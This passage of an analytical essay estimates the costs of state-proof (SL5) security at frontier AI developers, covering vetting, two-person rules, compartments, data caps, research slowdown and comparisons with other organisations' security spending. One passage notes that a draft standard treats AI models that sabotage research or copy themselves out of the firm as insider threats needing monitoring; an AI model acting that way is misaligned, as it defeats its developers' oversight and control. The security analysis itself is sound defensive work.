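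Even the government's methods miss some spies. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Capable states also train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, and can place the same agent at any of several firms with similar hiring criteria. Recruiters can later deceive an employee who passed every check by pretending to work for a cause the employee supports. A firm with better vetting therefore still needs monitoring and two-person rules.

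### Escorts and two-person rules

Escorting someone avoids a background check but takes up the escort's working time. At an assumed $100 an hour, an escort costs as much as a year of SenL-5 vetting and monitoring after about 114 hours. Clearing someone is therefore cheaper if they spend more than three weeks a year in a Red Zone, while escorting is cheaper for occasional visitors, such as a repair crew.

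If a site has 20 such visitors every working day, they spend about 40,000 hours a year inside. The site needs 23 full-time escorts if each visitor must have a personal escort, but only six if one escort can watch four people. The draft doesn't set a ratio, but it requires every escort to hold SenL-5 clearance, so the firm can't hire temporary escorts at short notice.

The two-person rule adds the most staff at small sites. A hall that could run with one technician on duty needs five to cover all shifts, and requiring a second person on duty raises that to ten. At $200,000 each, the extra five cost $1 million a year. A hall that already has 20 technicians on duty meets the draft's rule without hiring anyone. RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter because nobody may interact with the system alone, even if colleagues are elsewhere in the building. A large hall might need more technicians to meet it,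 unless they already worked in pairs.

The draft also requires two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian. Keeping both available at all hours takes ten people, the number in the team estimate above. A firm with few requests still has to pay all ten, while a busier one might need more. If 500 requests a day each took two people ten minutes, the work would require about 35 full-time staff.

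### How many people may have access to the weights

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about this number. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a firm cuts it drastically, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run any code on the weights if the system restricts how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These limits don't depend on firm size, so a firm with 30,000 employees that keeps to them has the same number of people to screen as one with 300, and the cost of screening behaves like a fixed cost per firm.

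The argument for a low number is partly arithmetic. In Nevo's earlier example, a firm that is 98 percent sure of each of 50 people has a 36 percent chance that all of them are trustworthy. To have about the same chance, it must be 99 percent sure of each person in a group of 100, and 99.9 percent sure of each in a group of 1,000. With a larger group, the firm would have to vet more people and vet each one far more reliably.

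The amount of data that people can take out also grows with the number of accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove a one-terabyte model in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two months. With ten accounts, removing a tenth would take ten months, which leaves more time for someone to notice.

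The added cost depends mostly on personal protection. At SL5, RAND calls for senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive materials to have physical protection, such as guards, and support against foreign intelligence services, but it doesn't specify how much. The table assumes a Tier 5 check every six months, $6,000 a year for monitoring and, in the last column, one guard on duty at all hours at the earlier price of $876,000 a year.

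| People with access | Screening and monitoring, per year | With a personal guard at all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.4 million | $18 million |
| 50 | $0.9 million | $45 million |
| 100 | $1.8 million | $89 million |
| 1,000 | $18 million | $894 million |

A firm would probably give most of these people something cheaper than a full-time bodyguard, such as a home alarm and a number to call. But even if only one in ten had a guard, protection would cost far more than screening. For 1,000 people, the guards alone would cost $88 million a year, more than the whole minimum team.

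A limit in the low tens may also be too small for round-the-clock work. If the ten people who approve sensitive commands count towards a limit of 20, only ten places remain for everyone who maintains or studies the model. A second enclave with its own ten approvers would fill those places.

RAND proposes letting more people use the weights through interfaces that never show them the file. A researcher could fine-tune a model by sending in data and getting results back, without being able to copy the model. Building and testing each interface costs about the same for ten users as for a thousand. The firm spends more on engineering and less on vetting, bodyguards and monitoring. Researchers may lose time if the interface doesn't support what they want to do.

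### Ideas that many employees must know

A firm can keep its weights on a few servers, but research ideas spread through code, documents, meetings and memory. Limiting the data that leaves the building does not stop people from sharing ideas in conversation. At Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2025 workshop with 20 experts in San Francisco, participants pointed out that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

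A small team may be able to keep a training trick to itself, but engineers across the firm need to know many techniques in order to use them. Suppose 2,000 employees know ideas worth protecting from states, and 50 can reach the weights. At about $11,400 per person per year, SenL-5 vetting and monitoring would cost $570,000 a year for the 50 and $23 million for the 2,000. The cost has a fixed limit if the firm protects only the weights, but it grows with the research staff if the firm also protects ideas.

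Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing ideas into compartments so that no single employee knows everything. In their invented example, Dr. Chen, a researcher on a company's data team, wants to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second of their five security levels, Dr. Chen's manager asks the other team for a summary. At the third, someone cleared for the recipe prepares a version without the secret details, and the person in charge of the compartment authorises the transfer.

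Compartments add staff as well as delay. Each one needs an up-to-date list of members and, from the fourth level, its own encryption keys and an independent security test. At the fifth level, nobody in the most sensitive compartments may work in another. Suppose ten compartments share ten infrastructure engineers. If they couldn't share and each needed three of its own, the firm would have to employ 30.

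The number of possible pairs of compartments grows faster than the number of compartments. Five compartments have 10 possible pairs, and 20 have 190. If researchers in most pairs needed to exchange results, the cost of reviewing transfers would rise faster than headcount. A firm can avoid much of this cost by grouping closely related work into larger compartments, but each employee then knows more secrets.

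The measures at the top two levels affect employees' private lives. The fourth level includes mandatory holidays for people in sensitive jobs, so that whoever covers for them has a chance to notice misuse. Staff must also report personal relationships, accept limits on foreign travel and be searched when they leave secure offices. The fifth level may require staff to live on or next to the site. If housing cost $60,000 a year per person, housing 2,000 people would cost $120 million a year, about five times as much as vetting and monitoring them. Firms might also have to pay higher salaries to people who accept these conditions.

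The workshop participants agreed that insiders and human spies were among the main risks to ideas, but disagreed about whether the ideas were valuable enough to justify the disruption of protecting them. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong protection would be costly. A firm doesn't have to protect its weights and ideas equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that applies level 4 to its weights and level 2 to its ideas. Such a firm could limit the most expensive vetting to the people near the weights.

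### Headcount and computing

RAND's 5 percent rule for security staff is a benchmark, not a measurement of staffing at AI companies. With a minimum team of 120, the rule requires additional security staff only in firms with more than 2,400 employees. In smaller firms, the minimum team is a larger share of employees, at 12 percent in a firm of 1,000 and 40 percent in a firm of 300.

A constant share of headcount doesn't mean a constant share of training spending. If 5 percent of employees work on security and each costs $500,000, the firm pays $25,000 for every person it employs. The cost as a share of training spending is then

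share = $25,000 / training spending per employee.

If security staff make up 5 percent of headcount and cost $500,000 each, a developer above the minimum team size pays 2.5 percent of its model training spending for them when that spending is $1 million per employee, and 0.25 percent when it is $10 million. A developer with 5,000 employees and $50 billion in training spending would need 250 security staff at a cost of $125 million, or 0.25 percent. A developer with 1,000 employees and $1 billion in training spending would need the minimum team of 120, which costs $60 million, or 6 percent. If the requirement is 10 percent of headcount, the larger developer pays 0.5 percent and the smaller one still pays 6 percent, because 10 percent of its headcount is below the minimum.

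Headcount has very probably grown more slowly than computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year. A firm with 1,000 employees that hired at that rate would have 125,000 after three years. Spending has grown more slowly than computing because chips keep improving, so the gap between spending and headcount is smaller. If spending triples each year while headcount and the cost of security staff double, that cost falls by 70 percent as a share of spending in three years.

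Automation could widen the gap. Thiergart and colleagues designed the draft mainly for a developer close to fully automating its AI research. Such a firm could run many more experiments without hiring more researchers to vet.

AI agents that do the research also need monitoring. The draft describes models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the firm as a distinct kind of insider threat, though this first version contains no measures specific to them. If agents use half of a firm's computing, and the models that monitor them use 2 percent as much as the agents do, monitoring would cost 1 percent of training spending at a firm of any size. At a firm that spends $50 billion a year on training, that is $500 million a year, four times the cost of its 250 security staff.

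## Slower research and delayed computing

Security rules also slow research, so a firm gets fewer results from its staff and chips while paying the same salaries and electricity bills. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage considers this slowdown the main cost of security at AI companies, ahead of the people, hardware and software it requires.

The loss begins only when the rules take effect. Nevo points out that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

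### Waiting for approval

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. A researcher changes some code, runs it, looks at the result and changes it again. Inside a Weight Enclave, each new version has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs.

How much a delay slows research depends on how long the rest of the experiment cycle takes. RAND's SL4 benchmark has a 24-hour wait for changes to code that handles the weights. That wait halves the number of experiments a researcher can complete one after another if each takes a day to write and run, but reduces it by only about 7 percent if each takes two weeks. It therefore slows quick exploratory work, such as studying a model's inner workings, proportionally much more than a long training run. Researchers can recover some of the time by working on several experiments at once, but they still have to wait for a result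 before using it to design the next experiment.

Thiergart and colleagues limit the slowdown by relaxing the code review requirement outside the enclaves. In the wider SL5 Network, code that hasn't had a full human review can run on confined machines with few privileges. Lower-risk models can also run there, so a team can test many ideas on them first. Work that needs the newest model's weights has to stay in the enclaves.

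Bringing in outside data causes further delays. The draft standard requires a firm to hold all external data in a separate staging area until automated screening has checked it for hidden attacks, and people review what the screening flags. If a team wants a million new documents and the screening wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers have 1,000 documents to read. At five minutes each, that is about two weeks' work for one person. The draft lets the firm review only a sample of the flagged documents, which is quicker, but the rest then either stay in quarantine or are accepted or rejected based on the sample.

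Researchers also use a lot of public software. A member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guesses in the blog post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* that independent developers maintain many of the packages a frontier company uses. The company could write its own versions, but that would take engineers away from other work. The new versions may also contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public ones, because fewer people have used them.

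### Divided knowledge and closed rooms

When a firm splits its research into compartments, fewer people look at each problem. The Apollo Research member expects researchers to have fewer colleagues to consult, see fewer useful results from other teams, and enjoy their work less when security rules keep interrupting it. Some teams will also repeat experiments already done in another compartment. If 5 percent of experiments are such repeats, a firm that spends $1 billion a year on training wastes up to $50 million of it.

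Thiergart made the strongest public objection to compartments in the 2025 talk *Security*. Thiergart said the extreme form typical of US government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" because AI companies need to keep innovating at a competitive pace. Thiergart also considered government clearances too slow for the industry and thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to data centres in the desert.

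The draft standard, which Thiergart co-wrote ten months later, deals with the last problem by allowing secure offices in cities. But it bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in every Red Zone. A team split between two secure offices can't hold a video call about its protected work from inside them, so its members must write to each other or travel.

An employee who spends 20 minutes a day putting away a phone and passing through vestibules loses about 4 percent of an eight-hour day. If the employee costs $500,000 a year, the lost time is worth about $21,000 a year, nearly twice the $11,400 estimated earlier for vetting and monitoring.

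### Limits on data leaving an enclave

The cap on outgoing data slows a thief, but it can also slow researchers. The draft lets each firm set the exact limit. RAND's 2024 benchmark for an isolated SL5 network, 50 gigabytes a month, shows how restrictive such a cap could be.

At roughly four bytes of text per token, the monthly limit of 50 gigabytes covers about 12.5 billion tokens, far more than a research team could read. Researchers who study how a model works need the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token, which take up far more space than text. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer, they take up 2 megabytes per token, so the limit would cover only 25,000 tokens, less text than most novels contain.

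A firm can use less outgoing bandwidth by analysing data inside the enclave and sending out only the conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. But code must be signed before it can run in the enclave, so a team that analyses data there spends more time waiting for approval.

The same cap would restrict sales. Sending 1,000 tokens a day to each of a million customers would take about 120 gigabytes a month, more than twice the limit. The firm would also need to find an acceptable way to connect them. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a firm at SL5 could keep running models at all. Lost sales would leave less money for research.

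### Training across several sites

The encrypted drives that firms must use for large transfers between enclaves can carry plenty of data. A courier who delivers 100 terabytes in a day averages more than a gigabyte per second, but none of the data arrives until the end of the day.

In conventional training, chips combine their updates after every step. If each step takes ten seconds, they do this 8,640 times a day, but a daily courier allows only one exchange. The draft's speculative workaround therefore involves reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating attempts at problems. Each site can do that separately for a while, although the attempts become less useful as the sites' copies of the model diverge.

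Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to replace the couriers. If the links can't, a firm with 60 percent of its computing at one site and 40 percent at another has to fit its largest run into the first site and use the second for other work. The firm loses 4 percent of the value of its computing if that other work is worth 90 percent as much as helping with the largest run, and 20 percent if it is worth half as much.

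### Is the slowdown worth it?

No published opinion on the total slowdown is backed by a measurement, and RAND's experts disagreed about it. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, discussed the company's security plans in *The Checklist* (2024). The security standard for ASL-4, a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk, was meant to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks, which puts it close to RAND's SL4. Bowman called it "a rough upper limit" on what Anthropic expected to manage "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts". By that judgement SL5 would interfere heavily, but Bowman doesn't explain which measures would do so or by how much. He was also giving a personal view, not a company commitment.

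One respondent to the essay agreed in a published reply that SL5 would be "a large tax", particularly for a firm that introduced it in a hurry, but still wanted it for any AI that could greatly speed up AI research. The respondent expected that by then national security would matter more and commercial sales much less, so a firm would give up less by closing its network. This reasoning applies to lost customers but not to slower research, which would matter as much as ever.

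Brundage accepts that a firm can bear only a limited slowdown, and that adopting every security measure at once would be disruptive. A hypothetical 50 percent slowdown would be untenable for a firm acting alone, because no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A firm with a three-month lead would lose it in six months at half speed, or in two and a half years at 90 percent of full speed. If the competitor adopted the same rules, neither would gain on the other.

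Brundage nevertheless thinks the weights of some models are worth protecting from states. Almost no one who uses a model needs direct access to its weights, not even most of the developer's own researchers, so they could use interfaces like the ones RAND proposes. Governments and companies can share the cost of designing these interfaces. Research ideas leak much more easily than weights, and Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much.

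Brundage's optimism is compatible with Thiergart's objection to extreme compartmentalization, because a firm that protects only its weights can avoid most of the loss from dividing knowledge. But the draft standard covers research as well as weights, so Brundage is optimistic about a narrower goal than the SL5 Task Force's.

The Apollo Research member expects state-proof security to slow research "a lot" but calls this "a minimal price to pay" for companies whose technology might cause extreme harm. Safety research could suffer more than other research, according to the post, because much of the most promising work needs wide access to the most powerful models. Slower safety research would hurt the public as well as the firm.

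### What a late data centre costs

The cost of opening a data centre late is easier to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt American site and estimates that each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion.

The model covers 12 years of operation with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which the owner replaces every four years. Computing initially sells for $10 per GB200 hour, and prices fall as newer chips come out. The chips are busy 70 percent of the time. The site takes a year to reach full capacity, and at the end of the 12 years it is worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The model discounts future money at 6 percent a year, after inflation.

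That last assumption explains most of the result. Postponing an entire project by a year, with all its costs and revenues, reduces its present value by

1 − 1/1.06 = 5.7 percent.

This nearly equals the published loss. The percentage would therefore be about the same at a site of any size, and a gigawatt campus would lose roughly $5.5 billion.

A three-month delay costs $178 million in the model, about a third of the cost of a year's delay rather than a quarter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the model discounts money in whole years, so the cost jumps when a delay pushes a chip purchase into the next year. Smooth discounting would give about $145 million.

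A loss of $550 million, spread over 12 years at 6 percent, comes to $66 million a year. That is 7.7 percent of the $850 million a year that such a site costs at Epoch AI's rate, about the same share as the 50 percent building premium in the earlier example. A three-month delay comes to 2.5 percent of the annual cost.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a firm that learns early about a delay can often postpone buying them. If the chips are already in place and a 100-megawatt site is waiting for a security inspection, the firm forgoes nearly $200 million in revenue each month. One month lost at the end can cost about as much as three months lost at the beginning, unless the firm can use the chips for less sensitive work in the meantime.

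Nobody has published an estimate of how long security would delay computing, and it may cause no delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American sites take about 18 months to start operating with their own generators and 30 months with a grid connection. A secure building that takes 24 months would be ready before the grid connection, but would delay a site with its own generators by six months.

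The model also uses the rental price as the value of computing. A developer that trains its own models could lose more than that if the delay let a competitor release a better model first.

### Why the cost doesn't fade with size

A uniform slowdown sets a floor under the security share, as encryption does. If a firm spends *T* a year on training, has fixed security costs of *F* and loses a fraction *s* of its research output to security rules, its security share from these two sources is

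share = *F*/*T* + *s*.

With fixed costs of $100 million and a 10 percent slowdown, the combined cost is 20 percent of spending at a firm that spends $1 billion a year and 10.2 percent at one that spends $50 billion. A 1 percent slowdown costs the larger firm $500 million a year, about seven times the cost of the minimum security team.

The fraction *s* has to measure lost research, which can be much smaller than lost working time. Chips can keep running while researchers wait at a door. A common way to model this is

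research output = computing^(1−*a*) × labour^*a*,

where *a* reflects how much progress depends on people. If security rules waste 20 percent of researchers' time, output falls by 8.5 percent when *a* is 0.4 and by 4.4 percent when it is 0.2. Valuing the full 20 percent at the firm's training spending would overstate the cost.

The slowdown probably differs between firms. The ban on direct links between enclaves mainly hurts large developers, but a small developer has less other work for its chips when a protected job stops. If its only enclave sits idle during 12 one-day approvals a year, it loses 3.3 percent of its computing time. A larger firm could fill those days with jobs that are already approved.

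Small firms may also wait longer for each approval. If only one reviewer understands a piece of code, work stops when that person is on holiday, whereas a larger firm can have several such reviewers. Restricting researchers to information about their own projects could slow either kind of firm more. Researchers at a small laboratory may depend on knowing everything about each other's work. A company with thousands of researchers has already divided them into teams, but it has more shared knowledge to lose.

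In these examples, the larger firm loses 4 percent because of its second site and the smaller one loses 3.3 percent to idle days. These losses are nearly equal, though under other assumptions either firm could lose more than the other. A uniform percentage is a reasonable starting point until firms publish better figures.

### AI agents inside the secure network

Automated research would remove some of these losses, because AI agents don't have to commute to a secure office, lock up phones or move to the desert. They can work inside the SL5 Network day and night, and a firm could give each copy only the information it needs for one task.

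But agents work quickly, so any remaining human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. If an experiment takes 40 hours of work and eight hours of approval, approval takes up 17 percent of the total. If agents cut the work to four hours, that share rises to 67 percent, and reviewers would have to finish in 48 minutes to bring it back to 17 percent. Agents can run other experiments while they wait, so the chips don't have to sit idle, but a series of experiments that build on one another would still be slow.

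The draft standard includes confined machines partly to address this problem, since agents can run experiments on them without a full human review. A protected model can also send a short plan out of its enclave for less capable models to carry out. This uses little bandwidth, but the less capable models may do the work less well.

A firm that doesn't trust its newest model may let it do little research. The Apollo Research member warns that this restriction will slow the firm's research substantially once models perform as well as human researchers. If agents would make all of a firm's research three times as fast, but security rules allow them to do only half of it, the firm becomes 1.5 times as fast and gets half as much done as a competitor without the rules. Brundage considered a slowdown of this size untenable for a firm acting alone.

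Automated review could relieve the bottleneck. Developing a reviewer that a state can't fool would be largely a fixed cost, which a large developer could bear more easily unless firms shared the result. The computing power needed to run it would rise in proportion to the amount of code the agents write, so that part of the cost would grow with the firm.

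## How security spending scales in other organisations

AI developers don't publish their security budgets, but statistical agencies, industry groups and the US government have measured what other organisations spend. Most of these organisations buy protection far weaker than SL5. Their figures still show how fast security spending rises with an organisation's size and which parts of the budget grow.

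Economists describe this kind of relationship with an elasticity. If a firm with *N*₁ employees spends *S*₁ on security and a larger firm with *N*₂ employees spends *S*₂, then

elasticity = ln(*S*₂/*S*₁) / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁).

An elasticity of 0 means spending does not change with firm size, as with a firm-level fixed cost, and an elasticity of 1 means it is proportional to size. At 0.9, doubling a firm's size raises its spending by 87 percent (2^0.9 = 1.87).

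If a budget combines a fixed cost and a proportional one, the elasticity equals the proportional part's share of the total, so it rises with firm size. In the earlier example of a $10 fixed cost plus 5 cents per training dollar, the elasticity is 0.33 for the firm that spends $100 on training, 0.83 at $1,000 and 0.98 at $10,000. An elasticity estimated from a survey therefore applies only to firms of about the size surveyed.

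### Canadian firms

Canada has unusually good official data on cybersecurity spending. Statistics Canada sampled 12,462 firms with ten or more employees for *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024), and 71 percent responded. Large firms spent C$4.8 billion on preventing and detecting cyber incidents in 2023, medium-sized firms C$3.6 billion and small firms C$2.6 billion.

Dividing these totals by the number of firms gives the 2023 averages in the table. The earlier averages come from Statistics Canada's *Digital Insights*. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

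| Firm size | Number of firms | Assumed average staff | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Per employee, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10–49 employees) | 170,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $19,000 | $15,000 | $765 |
| Medium (50–249) | 30,000 | 100 | $68,000 | $83,000 | $120,000 | $1,200 |
| Large (250 or more) | 5,000 | 1,700 | $667,000 | $1,008,000 | $960,000 | $565 |

The staff numbers are rough guesses. *Analysis on small businesses in Canada, fourth quarter of 2025* (Palmer, Tam and Johnston, 2025) reports that businesses with 100 or more employees employ 10.1 million people. If all of them worked for the 5,000 large firms, the average large firm would have about 2,000 employees. The table uses 1,700 because some of them work for firms with 100 to 249 employees.

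Between small and large firms, the elasticity of security spending with respect to firm size is 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the year. Doubling a firm's size therefore raises spending by 86 to 93 percent, which is close to proportional.

However, only 56 percent of firms reported any spending on prevention or detection in 2023, and the firms that spent nothing pull down the average for small firms. If every medium-sized and large firm spent something, about 47 percent of small firms did, at an average of $33,000 each. Comparing only the firms that spend gives an elasticity of 0.76, so doubling a firm's size raises spending by 69 percent. This lower elasticity is the better comparison for AI developers that aim for SL5, because they all have to spend something.

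### Security's share of the budget

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed 1,350 organisations for *NIS Investments 2024* (2024) and found that firms with fewer than 250 employees spent a larger share of their IT budgets on security than larger firms did. The agency put this down to baseline investments that organisations of any size need.

The baseline seems to consist more of tools and services than of people. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) surveyed 1,080 organisations for the same agency. Smaller firms had proportionally smaller security teams, even though they spent a high share of their IT budgets on security. Of these firms, 94 percent had difficulty attracting security staff, compared with 83 percent of large firms. An ordinary small firm can buy software or hire a contractor instead of recruiting, but RAND's rules for SL4 exclude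 contractors from much of the work.

Two other surveys found little or no advantage for large firms. The security company Kaspersky surveyed organisations in 27 countries, as reported by CIO Africa. Large firms had a median security budget of $5.7 million and a median IT budget of $41.8 million, a ratio of 13.6 percent. For small and medium-sized firms, the medians were $0.2 million and $1.6 million, or 12.5 percent, but these figures are rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 16 percent.

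The other survey, *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), covered several countries and measured security spending as a share of revenue. The median was similar for small and large firms, but large firms were more likely to spend a high share. High-tech and low-tech firms differed more than large and small firms did, so the type of business may matter more than its size.

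Averages also hide large differences between firms. The research company IANS collected budget data from 681 heads of security, mostly in the United States, for its *2024 Security Budget Benchmark Summary Report*. The average security budget was 0.69 percent of revenue, but the median was 0.32 percent, so half of the companies spent less than half the average. The difference in security spending between two firms of the same size can easily exceed the effect of doubling in size.

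In IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), 47 percent of the heads of security who responded said revenue had grown faster than their budget, and 21 percent said the opposite. This fits an elasticity below 1 as firms grow, but many companies were also holding down spending that year because of economic uncertainty.

These figures are less precise than they look. In 2024, IANS put security at 13.2 percent of IT spending, but a year later it gave the 2024 figure as 11.9 percent. A survey of retailers and hospitality companies, which Help Net Security describes in *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, put security at 0.75 percent of revenue and all IT at 3.9 percent. Those two figures imply that security takes 19 percent of the IT budget, but the survey put it at 5.8 percent. Different respondents may have answered different questions.

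The consultancy Gartner notes that few accounting systems list security separately. Employees with other duties do much of the work, and some of the cost is included in the price of network equipment. Gartner also found that secure organisations sometimes spend a smaller share of their IT budgets on security than average. A low security spending figure can therefore reflect good engineering, poor protection or incomplete accounts.

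### Threats that grow with the firm

Ordinary firms mainly face criminals, and larger firms have more to steal and more ways in. Cyber incidents affected 30 percent of large Canadian firms in 2023, compared with 16 percent of all firms. Recovery cost large firms an average of about $100,000 each, medium-sized firms $10,000 and small firms $1,800. The elasticity of these recovery costs is 0.91, almost the same as the 0.93 for prevention costs that year.

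Prevention cost about nine to twelve times as much as recovery in all three size groups. This suggests that firms spend roughly in proportion to what they stand to lose. If so, spending rises almost in proportion to firm size partly because larger firms face greater threats, and the pattern doesn't show that the same level of protection costs twice as much at a firm twice the size.

The Canadian elasticity is a poor guide to the cost of SL5, because an OC5 attacker is just as strong when the AI developer is small.

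Many ordinary firms also spend less than they need to, and small firms seem to fall further short. In the 2025 IANS survey, 72 percent of security heads with teams of fewer than ten said they were understaffed, compared with 19 percent of those with teams of 100 or more. IANS explains that a small team has to provide baseline security in every important area but has too few people to assign a specialist to each. In the European survey for 2024, 34 percent of smaller firms said they would be unable to ask for the extra money needed to comply with new EU security rules.

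To meet the same standard as large firms, small firms would have to raise their spending by a larger percentage, which would lower the elasticity. If adequate protection cost small Canadian firms twice what those with a security budget now spend, and cost large firms 20 percent more than they now spend, the elasticity would fall from 0.76 to 0.65. Doubling a firm's size would then raise spending by 57 percent. The two increases are invented, but the elasticity would fall whenever small firms had the larger percentage shortfall.

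Even the better-funded organisations are far from SL5. Philippou and colleagues found that 30 percent of organisations had not assessed their security in the past year and 28 percent took more than three months to fix critical flaws. The main reason for spending was regulatory compliance, which 70 percent of organisations named, while only 22 percent named geopolitical threats.

### What the US government spends on secrecy

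The US government tries to protect its secrets from capable states, and it has published estimates of the cost. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* estimates that 41 agencies spent $7.7 billion protecting classified information in fiscal year 2005. The total excludes the CIA, whose costs are classified.

The last column of the table is a judgement about what makes each cost grow.

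| Category | Cost, 2005 | Share of total | Probably grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | $3.6 billion | 47% | Machines and users |
| Management and planning | $1.2 billion | 16% | Number of agencies, and partly their size |
| Personnel security | $1.15 billion | 15% | Cleared people |
| Physical security | $1 billion | 13% | Sites and floor area |
| Classifying and declassifying | $367 million | 5% | Secret documents |
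| Training | $219 million | 3% | Cleared people |

Protecting computers cost more than vetting people and guarding buildings combined. Only management and planning looks like a mainly fixed cost, since each agency needs its own security office and procedures. If that cost were entirely fixed and all other security costs grew in proportion to the agency, doubling an agency's size would raise its security costs by 84 percent. The actual increase could be higher, because larger agencies need larger security offices, or lower, because some computer security work is the same for any number of machines.

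Later figures support the link between personnel security costs and the number of people. Spending on personnel security rose by about 22 percent in 2016, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that much of the increase came from more background investigations. There is no similar evidence on whether physical security costs rise with the number of sites.

Total security spending doesn't rise and fall with the number of new secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that agencies created fewer new secrets in 2016 than in any earlier year on record, while the government's secrecy costs reached a record $16.89 billion. Agencies still had to protect their older secrets and pay for the computers and vetted staff that handled them. A few years earlier, the Federation had noted that some essential security costs don't depend on how much an agency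 classifies. Similarly, an AI developer would probably save little by training two protected models a year instead of four if the enclave and its staff stayed in place.

The US government's security classification costs reached $18.39 billion in fiscal year 2017, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). That is 2.4 times the 2005 figure, but part of the increase comes from counting more agencies. The 2009 total left out the CIA and five other intelligence organisations, the National Coalition for History reported. By 2016, the intelligence agencies accounted for about 14 percent of the total.

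Contractors are more like AI developers, since they are private companies that protect secrets from states. According to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018), they spent another $1.5 billion in 2017, or about 8 percent of the combined total. But the government writes their rules and investigates their staff, so this figure excludes costs that an AI developer without government help would have to pay.

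Classification and declassification made up only 5 percent of the 2005 total. An AI developer doesn't need all of the government's rules for marking documents and releasing them decades later, but leaving out this spending would raise the computer systems' share only from 47 to 49 percent. These rules are therefore not a strong reason to dismiss the comparison.

The share for computers is probably high at AI developers too, because they have far more computing power per employee than a government agency. For the same reason, vetting and staff training, which took 18 percent of the government's security budget, would probably take much less of a developer's.

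The totals also seem to leave out the slowdown cost. FCW reported that outdated classification policies were keeping security agencies from sharing critical information, and none of the categories in the 2005 breakdown covers that kind of loss. A developer that modelled its own budget on the government's figures could miss one of its largest costs.

Newer figures are harder to use. The Information Security Oversight Office began a multi-year overhaul of its data collection in 2018, and ClearanceJobs describes recent clearance cost figures as volatile. The 2005 breakdown is old, but it shows more clearly how the costs divide. Computers probably account for a larger share of costs today, since agencies now store and send more secrets electronically.

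### Rules that vary with risk

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with security rules that burden small organisations more than large ones. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, compares American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the power grid, health care, payment cards and government contractors.

The rules for contractors who handle classified information are the closest to SL5. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told earlier investigators that these rules and the related cybersecurity requirements were a significant barrier to government work. Firms must pay for the initial set-up, then for upgrades, new security plans, assessments and training. Few have a dedicated security team, and some have given up defence work. These complaints are consistent with a high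 fixed cost, although businesses have an interest in complaining about regulation.

Many regulators try to make their rules proportionate, mostly to the danger an organisation poses. The US chemical security programme, whose legal authority expired in 2023, applied only to facilities with more than a certain quantity of high-risk chemicals, regardless of the company's size. The US government's programme for approving cloud services has low, moderate and high tiers, based on how much harm a breach could do.

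This kind of proportionality gives little relief to a small AI developer with a frontier model. Mitch and colleagues outline a possible law that would set tiers by the amount of computing used in training. Developers of any size would face the same requirements if their models fell in the same tier. A developer below the threshold would avoid the cost.

A threshold like this would at first exclude the firms with the smallest training budgets, for which a fixed cost would take the largest share of spending. But computing gets cheaper each year, so if the threshold stayed the same, firms with smaller and smaller budgets would cross it and have to bear that cost. Regulators could raise the threshold, as long as losing the older models had become less dangerous.

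Another approach is to set a goal and let each organisation decide how to reach it. The chemical programme had 18 such goals. If a university stores dangerous chemicals in one building, for example, controlling access to that building makes more sense than fencing the campus. An AI developer with one small enclave could save on construction in the same way.

Flexible rules require more expertise, however, because the organisation has to assess its own risks and defend its plan to an inspector. Smaller health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that American privacy rules require, partly because they had few experts of their own. Flexibility can therefore lower the cost of each site while raising the firm's fixed cost.

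Someone also has to check that organisations do what they promise. The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. For an AI developer, part of the cost of such inspections would be fixed and part would depend on the number of sites.

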